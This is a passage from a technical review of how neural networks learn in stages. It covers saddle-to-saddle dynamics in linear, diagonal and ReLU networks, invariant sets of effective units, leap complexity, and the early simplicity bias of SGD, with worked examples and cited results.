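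Other work covers parts of this gap. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) gives an exact solution for a related matrix problem with general small initial weights, but applying it to random weights requires a further probability bound. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) lists rigorous results for diagonal linear networks and, under assumptions about the data, for some two-layer networks. It describes saddle-to-saddle dynamics in wider classes of networks as a conjecture.

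The order of learning affects the final function when the data allow many solutions. Jacot and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one from 20% of its entries. Lazy networks found matrices of almost full rank and predicted the missing entries no better than a matrix of zeros. With small enough starting weights, the test error approached zero. A bias toward low rank helps on this task because the true matrix has rank one, so the result does not show that small starting weights help on every problem.

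These results concern gradient flow. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that the noise from random batches mainly changes the timing of learning. In an experiment, a six-layer network learned five modes from strongest to weakest with or without random batches, but took longer with them. They also proved that, for aligned and balanced weights, the noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned that mode. Experiments without those assumptions gave qualitatively similar results.

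### How depth sharpens the separation

With L layers of weights and a balanced, aligned start, the strength of a mode grows at a rate proportional to

u^(2 − 2/L)·(s − u)

In a two-layer network, a small mode grows by a fixed percentage per unit of time. With three or more layers, that percentage rises as the mode grows. A deeper network therefore learns little for longer and then learns more abruptly, and a weaker mode is still tiny when a stronger one starts growing rapidly.

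Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, measured this separation in a simple model where the strength of each mode is the L-th power of a single weight. They called learning incremental if one mode is almost complete before the next has made much progress. Suppose that the stronger mode must reach 90% of its final strength before the weaker one reaches 10%. If the weaker mode has strength 1, their equation gives the following largest starting weights:

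| Strength of the stronger mode | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.084 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 0.0027 | 0.16 |
| 1.1 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.045 |

Gissin and colleagues proved that for a model to learn the two modes in clear stages, its starting strength must shrink as the modes become more similar, exponentially with two layers but only polynomially with more. They concluded that clear stages are hard to see in shallow models in practice. In the table, however, a two-layer model separates modes of strength 3 and 1 from quite ordinary weights, so depth matters most when the modes have similar strengths.

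### Every jump in a diagonal network

For two-layer diagonal linear networks, Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, described the whole sequence of saddles and the time of every jump. Each input has its own pair of weights:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢxᵢ

This model follows the same path as the diagonal model of Woodworth and colleagues, apart from constant factors. The result does not require whitened inputs, and continuously distributed inputs almost always meet its only condition on the data.

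While a coefficient βᵢ = aᵢwᵢ is near zero, the weights aᵢ and wᵢ grow exponentially at a rate given by the slope of the loss with respect to βᵢ. Their logarithm therefore increases by the total slope accumulated over time. If the weights start at size ε, the coefficient stays near zero until this total reaches about ln(1/ε), and then it jumps. The jump changes the slopes for the other coefficients, whose totals then grow at new rates. As ε shrinks, the jump times measured in units of ln(1/ε) approach fixed values, and the learning curve becomes a staircase.

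The order of the jumps is not always a simple list of inputs from most to least important. In a two-input example by Pesme and Flammarion, the best coefficients are −0.2 and 2, but training passes through these points:

(0, 0) → (0.2, 0) → (0, 1.6) → (−0.2, 2)

Because the inputs are correlated, the first input initially serves as a proxy for the second and receives a positive coefficient. This coefficient returns to zero when the second input replaces it, and later becomes negative. The number of nonzero coefficients therefore need not rise at every jump. As ε approaches zero, training still ends at the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which Woodworth and colleagues identified.

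Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, compared the training path before that point with the lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of absolute coefficients. When these networks start with small weights, longer training corresponds to a weaker penalty, so stopping early resembles choosing a stronger one. The training path matches the lasso solutions exactly if those solutions change monotonically as the penalty weakens, and approximately otherwise.

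### When the stages disappear

Modes of equal strength grow together. If all the singular values are equal, a two-layer linear network stays near the origin at first and then learns every mode at once, as Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. The first-escape theorem of Jacot and colleagues does not cover this case because it requires a unique strongest mode. Equal strengths also explain an exception that Gusev and colleagues observed. Their two-layer network kept its early accuracy when learning a permutation, where all modes have the same strength.

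A fully connected linear network with one output has only one singular mode, because a matrix with a single row has rank at most one, so training encounters no further saddles after it leaves the origin. Diagonal networks with one output can still learn in stages, since each input has its own weights.

Large random initial weights with no special structure usually remove the stages too. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* compares small and large initial weights in a five-layer network with 11 inputs and four outputs. The network learned its singular values one by one when the weights started small, but in no visible order when they started large.

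Large initial weights can still produce stages if the weight matrices start close to low rank. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, such networks did not start near a saddle, so their loss fell exponentially at first and plateaued later. When the starting rank matched the target, the loss fell exponentially without plateaus, yet the network still learned low-rank weights, as in the rich regime. A smooth exponential loss curve therefore does not by itself show that training is lazy.

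## How nonlinear features appear

Training a deep linear network can only change the slopes of a linear function. Training a nonlinear network also has to place bends in the function where they reduce the error. In a tanh network, the bends appear as the pre-activations grow. A ReLU network has corners from the start, which training has to move, and much of this movement happens while the weights are still tiny and the loss has hardly changed.

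### Early alignment in ReLU networks

Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero, so the error on each example is close to its target yᵢ. Only the examples that activate a unit contribute to its gradient. For a unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, let

D = sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples with w·xᵢ > 0

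Gradient flow then gives

dw/dt = a·D

da/dt = w·D

Suppose that the unit starts balanced, so that |a| equals the length of w, and write u for the direction of w. If a is positive, the direction and the length follow

du/dt = D − (D·u)u

d(ln ‖w‖)/dt = D·u

If a is negative, both right-hand sides change sign. Neither contains the length of w, so a unit turns at the same speed however small it is. Growing from size ε to an ordinary size takes time proportional to ln(1/ε), so if ε is small enough, the units finish turning before the output visibly changes.

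Two training examples are enough to show the result: the input (1, 0) with target 1 and the input (0, 1) with target −3.

| Unit at the start | Where its direction settles | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Positive a, active on the first example | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Negative a, active on the second example | (0, 1) | 3 |
| Any other | Inactive on both examples | 0 |

With random starting weights, about half the units become inactive and stop changing. The others form two groups, so a network with a thousand hidden units behaves like one with two. From then on, each group's combined strength follows the same equation as a mode of a two-layer linear network, with mode strengths of 3 and 1 in this example. If each group has a combined strength of 0.0001 once its units have turned, the two groups reach half their final strengths after about 1.7 and 4.6 units of time. The network first fits the target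 of −3 with one corner, pauses, and then adds a second corner to fit the other target.

For general data, the fastest-growing direction is the one in which the unit's output, ReLU(u·x), correlates most strongly with the target. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on saddle-to-saddle dynamics, list several names for this effect, including quantisation (Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly, 2018) and condensation (Luo and colleagues). *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) reviews such results for shallow networks and describes how, at later saddles, new groups of units can emerge or an existing group can split in two.

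Sometimes a group that needs to split does not. Suppose that all the units still learning are active on every training example. On these examples the network is then linear, and training takes it towards the best linear fit. At that point the errors rᵢ satisfy the usual condition for least squares,

Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ = 0

This sum also drives the weights of every active unit, so training stops even if the errors are large. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Boursier and Flammarion, among others, in which early alignment leaves the units pointing in a few unhelpful directions when a good fit needs units pointing in many. Boursier and Flammarion therefore called early alignment "a two-edged sword" in the title of a paper.

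### When ReLU networks learn exactly like linear ones

On some data sets, condensation removes the effect of the corners altogether. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, identified a symmetry condition under which this happens. The inputs must be distributed symmetrically around zero and the target must be an odd function of the input, so that for every example with input x and target y, the data also contain the input −x with target −y.

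A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases cannot represent a nonlinear odd function. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the network's output is the sum of a linear function and an even function, which has the same value at x and −x. If the output is odd, the even part must be zero, so only the linear part remains.

Training also follows the path of a linear network, which is a stronger result. Every unit is active on exactly one member of each mirrored pair, and both members have the same product yx. The sum D is therefore half the sum over the whole data set, whichever way the unit points. Every unit with a positive outgoing weight turns towards this common direction r, and every unit with a negative one turns towards −r. If the two groups have equal strength S, their combined output is

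S·ReLU(r·x) − S·ReLU(−r·x) = S·(r·x)

The corners cancel, as they do in the "looks linear" initialisation. With that initialisation, the cancellation normally ends at the first training step, but here the symmetry of the data preserves it throughout training.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the ReLU network then passes through the same functions as a linear network during training, but at half the speed and with weights √2 times as large. A leaky ReLU network that multiplies negative inputs by 0.5 learns at three quarters of the linear speed. The theorem assumes that the weights have already aligned exactly with one direction and that the two groups have exactly equal strength. Both assumptions become accurate when the initial weights are tiny and the network is very wide. In a simulation that started from small random weights, the rescaled weights of the two networks differed by less than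 0.3%.

Theorists often omit biases and use normally distributed inputs with mean zero, which satisfy the first half of the condition. If the target is also linear, the equivalence means that their results for a two-layer ReLU network may be about linear networks. It also explains an earlier observation that ReLU networks took about twice as long as linear ones to learn such tasks.

The symmetry can also prevent a network from learning. One published data augmentation method adds the mirrored example (−x, −y) for every (x, y). If no linear function separates the classes, this can make the task impossible for a bias-free two-layer network that might have learned it from the original data.

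A second hidden layer lifts the restriction on odd functions. A bias-free ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)) − ReLU(ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(−x₂))

This function is odd but not linear. It equals 1 at both (2, 1) and (1, −1) but 3 at their sum, (3, 0). Deep bias-free networks still resemble linear ones in some ways. Zhang and colleagues found that when the target was linear, the networks' weights became low-rank, as in deep linear networks.

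Less symmetric data can also lead to linear solutions. According to Zhang and colleagues, Boursier and Flammarion constructed a data set of three points with one input variable on which a two-layer ReLU network converges to the ordinary least squares fit. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2022) found that even leaky ReLU networks with biases perform linear regression on certain one-dimensional data. The biases start at zero and do not move far enough to place the corners of the network's function where they are needed.

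### The first escape of deep ReLU networks

With several hidden layers, the weights of different layers have to align with one another as well as with the data. Bantzis and colleagues studied this for bias-free ReLU networks near the origin. They replaced the loss by its approximation for tiny outputs, which for a network with one output is

L₀(θ) = Σᵢ gᵢ·f(xᵢ; θ)

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on example i, evaluated at zero output. With L layers of weights, multiplying all the weights by λ multiplies L₀ by λᴸ. As with a single unit, the equations for the proportions between the weights therefore separate from the equation for their overall size. If the proportions converge, a small enough start gives them time to do so before the outputs become large.

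An escape direction is a set of proportions among the weights that stays fixed as they grow. Each direction has an escape speed, and the optimal escape direction has the highest. For weights of a given total size, this direction lowers L₀ the most.

The optimal escape direction is simplest in the later layers. There the weight matrices are close to rank one, and the ReLUs have little effect because most of the pre-activations that matter are positive. For layer ℓ, Bantzis and colleagues proved that the share of the squared singular values outside the largest one is at most

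8c/(√ℓ − c)

as long as ℓ is greater than c². The same bound holds for the activations and for the relative effect of the ReLUs. The constant c depends on the data and falls as the escape speed rises.

The proof starts from the fact that escaping quickly requires a large output from weights of limited size. A layer that divides its signal among several directions passes on a smaller signal than one that concentrates its weights on a single direction. These reductions multiply with depth, so a fast escape can include only a limited number of such layers. Once the signal is nearly one-dimensional, later layers would waste weight by using more directions.

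The bound is informative only if it is below 1, which requires ℓ > 81c². For the eight-point example that follows, the inputs and loss slopes give c ≈ 38 at an escape speed of ½. If a deeper network escaped at the same speed, the bound would be uninformative for the first 115,000 layers. The theorem establishes a trend with depth but gives no useful estimate for networks of ordinary size.

In one example, eight points are evenly spaced on a circle, with targets that alternate between +1 and −1. In a network with three layers of weights, the fastest escape from the origin with rank-one matrices has speed √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Bantzis and colleagues found a faster one, with speed 0.5, in which the first matrix has rank two. Its four first-layer units point along the positive and negative axes, and the second layer combines them into a multiple of |x₁| − |x₂|. The early layers of ReLU networks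 can therefore behave differently from those of deep linear networks, which always leave the origin with every matrix at rank one.

Training may not find the fastest escape direction. In experiments on the eight points, wider networks more often found an escape faster than 0.41. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently wide networks find the fastest direction in general, because some of their many units are likely to start near it. They also note that finding it is computationally hard even for shallow networks, so the necessary width could be exponentially large.

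In an MNIST experiment that continued past the first escape, a network with six layers of weights paused at two saddles. After the first, each weight matrix had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second appeared towards the end of training. The plateaus were more distinct than in a network with four layers. These results fit a further conjecture that deep ReLU networks learn functions of increasing bottleneck rank. The bottleneck rank of a function is the smallest number k for which the function can be computed in two steps with only k numbers passed between them. A function of bottleneck rank one may bend in many places, but it has to reduce its input to a single number along the way.

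### Narrow networks inside wide ones

During training, linear networks pause at low-rank functions and ReLU networks at functions with few corners. Zhang and colleagues proposed a common explanation based on the number of effective units, which is the smallest number of hidden units needed to express the network's current function. Their theory starts from the fact that every solution of a narrow network also exists in a wider one.

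Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached its best possible fit, a·σ(w·x), where its gradient is zero. A network with two hidden units can compute the same function in several ways.

1. It can give both units the incoming weights w and divide the outgoing weight between them, for instance into 0.3a and 0.7a. This works for any activation.
2. It can add a unit with all weights at zero, if the activation is zero at that point.
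3. With a ReLU, it can give the second unit any positive multiple of w and adjust the outgoing weights to match.
4. With a linear activation and more units, the incoming weights of a new unit can be any combination of the existing ones.

In all four cases, the gradient of the wider network is zero too. Its hidden activations and errors are the same as before, or multiples and sums of them, so each derivative is a combination of derivatives that were already zero. Fukumizu and Amari discovered the first two constructions in 2000. Zhang and colleagues added the other two and extended the argument to convolutional and attention layers.

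The best fit of a one-unit network usually leaves some error that a second unit could remove. The corresponding point in the wider network is then normally a saddle. It is always a saddle in a deep linear network that has not yet reached the rank it needs. In other networks the point could also be a local minimum, and ruling that out requires mild extra conditions.

Invariant sets connect these saddles. A set of weights is invariant if training that starts in it never leaves it. In the simplest example, identical units stay identical, as the discussion of zero weights showed. With ReLU, two units also stay proportional if all the weights of one start at the same positive multiple γ of the other's. Removing the first unit and multiplying the second's outgoing weight by 1 + γ² then leaves the network's output unchanged. In a linear network, any linear dependence between the units persists.

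Each such relation reduces the number of effective units by one. At a saddle with one effective unit, a small, carefully chosen push can break exactly one relation. The network then has two effective units, and gradient flow never raises the number above two. It therefore ends at a point where a two-unit network would also stop. This point may be another saddle, from which another push leads to three effective units.

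What counts as simple depends on the architecture.

| Architecture | One unit | A simpler function has |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected linear network | Hidden unit | Lower rank |
| Fully connected ReLU network | Hidden unit | Fewer kinks |
| Convolutional network | Kernel, a small filter applied across the input | Fewer kernels |
| Attention layer | Head, which combines information from different positions in a sequence | Fewer heads |

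This measure does not always agree with other ideas of simplicity. A single ReLU unit with a thousand nonzero incoming weights counts as simpler than two units that each depend on one input.

### Two ways to separate the stages

Random starting weights almost never lie exactly in a useful invariant set, so the theory also has to explain why training moves close to one. Zhang and colleagues found two reasons, one in the data and the other in the random initial weights.

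In two-layer linear networks, the separation between directions comes from the data. Every hidden unit grows, but the weights align early with the strongest singular mode, which brings the network close to the invariant set with one effective unit.

In other networks, a single unit outgrows the rest because it happened to start larger. This occurs when a unit's output is quadratic in its incoming weights, as in v·(w·x)². Near zero, the growth rate of such a unit is roughly proportional to the square of its size. The simplest equation with this property is

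v′ = v²

where v′ is the rate of change of v. Its solution is

v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t)

Suppose two units grow according to v′ = v², one starting at 0.01 and the other at 0.008. The first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second has reached only 1/(125 − 99), or about 0.038. The ratio between them has grown from 1.25 to 26. Under v′ = v, both units would grow exponentially at the same rate, and the second would be at 0.8 when the first reached 1.

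Smaller initial weights increase the separation. If the two units begin at 0.001 and 0.0008, the second is at about 0.004 when the first reaches 1. All units except the leading one therefore stay near zero, so the network is close to the invariant set in which their weights are exactly zero. Once the leading unit has fitted what it can, the same process repeats among the remaining units.

Zhang and colleagues tested the difference on linear networks and on linear self-attention, an attention layer without the usual normalisation of scores. A linear attention head's output contains the product of two sets of incoming weights, so it is quadratic in them. The two kinds of separation imply different responses to changes in width and data, and the simulations showed those responses.

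| | Separation by direction | Separation by unit |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Unequal strengths in the data | Unequal starting sizes |
| Example | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
| Effect of adding units | Little change | Shorter plateaus |
| Effect of equal strengths in the data | Only the first plateau remains | Plateaus shorten but remain |
| Resulting weights | Low-rank | Sparse |

Adding attention heads shortens the plateaus because the largest starting values in a bigger random sample lie closer together. The last row comes from the conference version of the work, where Zhang and colleagues call the two cases data-induced and initialisation-induced. Low-rank weights spread each learned feature over many units, whereas sparse weights confine it to one or a few. Unused units should therefore be easier to remove (prune) from sparse networks without changing the function much.

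For other activations, the first nonzero term of the Taylor series at zero suggests whether directions or units separate first, provided that this term is related to the target. The series for tanh begins with a linear term, so its directions separate. The series for z·tanh(z) begins with z², and in a simulation its units grew one at a time. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that units also separate if the first term has a power greater than two, because under an equation such as v′ = v³ the largest unit outgrows the others even more. ReLU has no Taylor series at zero, but they expect its directions to separate because it is linear on each side of zero.

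The parts of this account do not all have the same support.

| Step | Setting | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions of narrow networks have zero gradient in wider ones | Any depth, including convolution and attention | Proof |
| Invariant sets keep the number of effective units low | Any depth, including convolution and attention | Proof |
| Tiny weights align with the strongest direction | Two-layer linear networks | Proof for the approximate equations near zero |
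| One unit outgrows the others | Two-layer quadratic networks | Derivation from the approximate equations near zero |
| Training reaches the next saddle and the process repeats | Two-layer linear and quadratic networks | Heuristic argument and simulations |
| The same kinds of separation occur | ReLU, higher powers and deep networks | Conjecture and simulations |

The main gap in the theory is whether a network that approaches an invariant set will reach the saddle on it. A network close to the set drifts away over time, and nobody has worked out in general how close it must be to reach the saddle before it drifts away. Zhang and colleagues note that the entire sequence has been proved only for diagonal linear networks, in the limit of tiny starting weights.

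In one experiment, two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units were trained to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits, from starting weights with a standard deviation of one millionth. The loss fell in two abrupt drops. Each coincided with the growth of one singular value of the first weight matrix, while the third singular value stayed close to zero. The plateau between the drops was longer for digits that are harder to tell apart. According to the linear theory, its length depends on a singular value calculated from the data, which was 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but 1.38 for 3 and 5. The mechanism is therefore visible on real images, though only with starting weights far smaller than the usual initialization rules give.

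Deeper networks went through similar stages in simulations, and shortcuts made those stages faster. In a network with four layers of weights and a shortcut around two of them, the bypassed layers can stay near zero while the other two learn. The network then behaves much like a two-layer network, whose weights move away from zero sooner than a four-layer network's.

### Why tanh networks are an exception

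Networks with smooth S-shaped activations, the subject of the textbook account of nearly linear starts, need not learn in stages. A tanh network with tiny weights is almost linear, so its incoming weight vectors first align with one direction, making its weight matrix nearly rank one, as in a linear network. But a tanh network with a rank-one weight matrix does not necessarily behave as if it had only one unit.

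Consider two aligned tanh units with incoming weights 1 and 2 and the same outgoing weights. Their combined output is

tanh(x) + 2·tanh(2x)

Two tanh units whose input weights are positive multiples of each other, but differ in length, bend at different places, so together they can compute a function that one tanh unit cannot. For example, tanh(x) + 2·tanh(2x) has slope 5 at zero and approaches 3 for large x. The only single tanh unit that matches both values is 3·tanh(5x/3), but at x = 0.5 the pair gives 1.99 and the single unit gives 2.05. Two ReLU units with such weights could always be merged into one.

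While all the pre-activations are tiny, this difference in length hardly matters. It becomes important as the weights grow, because units with longer weight vectors reach the curved part of tanh first. The units then receive different gradients and need not remain proportional. The saddle of a one-unit network still exists, but nothing drives the network towards it.

Zhang and colleagues trained a tanh network with 50 hidden units to imitate a tanh network with two. After the first abrupt drop in the loss, its weights were close to rank one, as expected, but the theory did not cover the rest of training. They concluded that tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. Some may still have several plateaus on particular data, but a nearly linear start is not enough to produce them.

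This limits the textbook's second claim, that a network becomes nonlinear as its weights increase. In tanh networks, larger weights do cause the curvature, but this does not imply that the network adds nonlinear features one after another.

### Stages without a near-zero start

Small starting weights are not necessary for learning in stages either. A network can start far from every saddle and still reach one later, as in the earlier example of linear networks with large, nearly low-rank weights. Learning in stages depends on starting near an invariant set with fewer effective units than the task requires.

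The linear example with modes of strengths 3 and 1 shows how this works. If the stronger mode starts at 1 instead of 0.0001, while the weaker one still starts at 0.0001, the loss begins to fall at once, without the initial plateau. The stronger mode reaches half of its final strength after about 0.12 units of time instead of 1.7. The weaker mode still takes 4.6 units to reach half of its own, so the network still pauses at the saddle with one effective unit.

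For architectures that can learn in stages, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the distance between the starting weights and the nearest set of weights with few effective units determines how strongly the network learns features. If so, the initialisation scale matters because shrinking all the weights is an easy way to reduce that distance. Large random weights without low-rank structure are almost certainly far from all these sets, which is why they usually do not produce stages. The conjecture would cover small weights and large low-rank weights with one rule, but it is unproved.

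### Learning one feature after another as an algorithm

Bantzis and colleagues treat the stages of condensation in shallow networks as steps of an algorithm that alternates between finding a new unit to add and adjusting the weights of the active units to get the best possible fit. They attribute this description to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) and compare it with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a classical optimisation method that builds a solution one element at a time.

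In the ReLU example with two training examples, both groups of units form early, but the group pointing towards (0, 1) grows three times as fast, so it is added first. The network then fits the target of −3. Only the first example still has an error, and the group pointing towards (1, 0) is added next.

Real training does both tasks at once, since inactive units keep turning and growing while the active ones fit the data. The alternating description is plausible when the separation is strong, because one task then has almost no effect while the other is under way. Zhang and colleagues see their theory as a complement to *Alternating Gradient Flows*, whose algorithm reproduces the staircase-shaped learning curves of two-layer networks. The saddles and invariant sets in their theory help explain why gradient descent resembles that algorithm.

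### Targets with longer plateaus

The length of a plateau can also depend on how the parts of the target build on one another. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied targets that depend on only a few of d inputs, where the network does not know which ones matter. In the simplest case, each input is +1 or −1 at random, and the target is a sum of products of inputs, such as

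z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

The leap of such a target measures how hard it is. It is the largest number of new inputs that any one product introduces, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The target above has leap 1, because each product adds one new input. The single product z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 4. The sum z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ also has leap 4, since its products add one, two and four new inputs.

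The plateaus are long because the gradient signal is weak. A typical starting weight on one of d inputs is about 1/√d. To learn a product of k inputs, the network has to increase its weights on all k of them, but the gradient for each weight contains the other k − 1 weights as factors. The signal is therefore of order d^(−(k−1)/2), which is about 0.001 for four inputs out of 100. Averaging n random examples reduces their noise by a factor of √n, so detecting this signal takes about a million examples, or about d^(k−1) in general.

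Adding the right simpler products to a target can make it much easier to learn. For example, z₁ can be added to the target z₁z₂. Once the network has learned z₁, its weights on that input are no longer small, so the signal for z₂ in the product z₁z₂ has ordinary strength.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, for almost all targets of this kind, training with a new example at each step takes about d steps for a leap of 1 and about d^(L−1) steps for a leap L of at least 2. They compare this with kernel methods, which use fixed features as lazy networks do. For those methods, the largest number of inputs in any product sets a lower limit on the number of examples needed.

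| Target | Leap | Examples for a kernel method | Examples for a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 6 | At least about d⁶ | About d⁵ |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 3 | At least about d⁶ | About d² |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 1 | At least about d⁶ | About d |

If there are 100 inputs and we ignore constant factors, the network would need 10 billion examples for the first target, 10,000 for the second and 100 for the third. The kernel method would need a trillion for each.

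Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 100 inputs and 300 hidden units to learn a sum of four products. The products contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, and each included all the inputs of the one before. Both layers were trained together with a constant step size. The network learned the products in order, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, matching the prediction for leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. It spent most of the training time on the plateau before the largest leap.

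The proofs cover only two-layer networks with smooth activations and normally distributed inputs, for which the leap also counts powers of an input. The training procedure adjusts the first layer before the second, keeps the biases fixed and limits the size of the weights. For targets in which each product contains the one before and adds a leap of at least 2, Abbe and colleagues proved that the first layer finds the relevant inputs in sequence and that the largest leap determines the total time. To obtain the predicted length of each plateau, they had to change the step size during training and assume that the leaps increase. It remains open whether the same pattern holds when a large leap comes before a smaller one.

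These plateaus can occur even when the network does not start out nearly linear. In the proofs, each unit's incoming weight vector begins with length 1, so its pre-activations are of order one and its activation is already visibly curved. Only the outgoing weights begin very small. The network has enough curvature from the first step, but its units point in random directions, and with many inputs it takes a long time to find the few that matter.

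## Do practical networks start linear?

The experiments with the clearest plateaus used starting weights far smaller than the LeCun, Glorot or He rules give. Networks with ordinary starting weights also often behave linearly early in training, at least on the data. Small weights are one possible reason, but high-dimensional inputs can have the same effect even when pre-activations are of order one.

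### How much a linear classifier explains

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier can account for. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which uses random batches.) The measure compares individual predictions rather than overall accuracy, because two classifiers that are each right on 75% of examples may be right on different ones.

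Write Y for the label, F for the network's prediction and L for the linear classifier's prediction. The mutual information I(F; Y) is the number of bits that F reveals about Y. For two equally common classes, it is 0 for random guesses, about 0.19 at 75% accuracy and 1 for perfect predictions. The conditional version, I(F; Y | L), is the number of bits that F adds for someone who already knows L. The linear classifier then explains the share

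1 − I(F; Y | L)/I(F; Y)

Nakkiran and colleagues trained ReLU networks on four two-class tasks, with Glorot initial weights, plain SGD and a small step size. The image networks had four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of 2,000 units. The table shows the explained share at the step when the network first matched the linear classifier's performance and, for comparison, the share that a random classifier would explain if it predicted the labels equally well.

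| Task | Accuracy of best linear classifier | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by random classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 79% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 80% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 74% | 2% |
| Synthetic data with 100 inputs | 80% | 74% | 27% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 80% and 31% for the third task instead of the second, probably by mistake. At 58% accuracy, two classifiers with unrelated errors agree on about 51% of examples, so one should explain about 3% of the other's success, close to the 2% in the table.

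The paper's claim that a linear classifier explains almost all of the early performance is a little strong, since 20% to 26% remains unexplained at this point. The comparison with random classifiers still shows a clear preference for linear rules. This evidence is weakest for MNIST, where any classifier with 87% accuracy would explain about half of the early performance. For the third task, several linear classifiers do equally well, so the researchers chose one by fitting it to the network's predictions, which biases the explained share upward.

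The linear stage may also cover only a small part of learning. An 18-layer residual network exceeded 90% accuracy on the third task, while the best linear classifier reached 58%. Nakkiran and colleagues compared this network with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers and found a similar progression, though the stages were less distinct for the larger ones. They also found that networks kept what they learned in the linear stage, even when trained until they fitted every training example.

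*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) proves a stronger preference for linear rules, using synthetic data in which one input separates the classes linearly and others do so only through a nonlinear rule. A ReLU network with one hidden layer learns to rely almost entirely on the linear input. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its weights on that input become about √d times as large as those on a nonlinear input, where d is the number of inputs.

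A network can agree with a linear classifier on the data and still be nonlinear in its inputs. In one experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues, the data lay close to a line and had linear labels with 10% noise. After a few hundred steps, the boundary between the network's two predicted classes was strongly curved in regions away from the data, although a linear classifier still explained its predictions well. The measure also uses only predicted classes, so it can show learning while the outputs are still tiny, as in the accuracy well that Gusev and colleagues described.

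The textbook's explanation does not apply to these networks. Their ReLUs have a corner no matter how small the weights are, so small weights could not have made the starting function linear. Nakkiran and colleagues left open what causes the linear stage.

### Simple statistics before complex ones

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) asked which properties of the data a network uses at each stage of training. They made "clones" of the CIFAR-10 photographs that preserved only some of their statistics. They trained an 18-layer residual network on each clone, from the same starting weights, and tested it on the real photographs. As long as its accuracy matched that of a network trained on the real photographs, the missing statistics made no visible difference.

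| Training images | What they preserve | Steps with matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from one normal distribution per class | Mean and covariance of each class | About 50 |
| Images from ten generative networks, one per class | Some higher-order statistics as well | About 1,000 |
| CIFAR-5M, from a more realistic image generator | More of the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

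The first stage is short. Fifty steps of 128 images cover about an eighth of one pass through the training set, and the full run had 200 passes. Refinetti and colleagues found the same order of learning in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

Learning simple statistics is different from learning a linear function. They also analysed a single logistic unit, whose boundary between the classes is always straight. The boundary's direction depended first on the class means, then on the covariances, and finally on higher-order statistics. Conversely, a nonlinear boundary may require only simple statistics. If two classes have the same mean but different variances, the best boundary has to surround the narrower class, which no linear function can do, yet means and covariances may contain all the information needed. The match over the first 50 steps therefore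 does not prove that the network was linear.

Refinetti and colleagues repeated the test with a network pretrained on ImageNet. Its weights were large and strongly correlated, but it still used simple statistics before complex ones. This order therefore does not require small random weights. However, the network has normalisation layers, so its large weights do not imply large pre-activations.

*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) studies the same bias in transformers. For text, the frequencies of n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens (words or pieces of words), form a natural series of statistics. Suppose a language model represents each token by a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and outputs a score for every possible next token.

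- Single-token frequencies require only a constant set of scores.
- Pair frequencies require one set of scores for each current token. The scores are then linear in the input list.
- Triple frequencies generally require a separate adjustment for each pair of preceding tokens. This involves products of input values, so the scores are no longer linear.

A language model that learned unigrams, then bigrams, then longer n-grams would move from a constant function to a linear one and then to nonlinear ones. This could happen with weights of any size, because a common pair of tokens supplies many more training examples than a rare triple. A similar first stage can occur in networks with an output bias, which can fit the average target while the other weights are still small. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) studies this stage and how bias terms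 affect the early training of linear networks.

### A linear start without small weights

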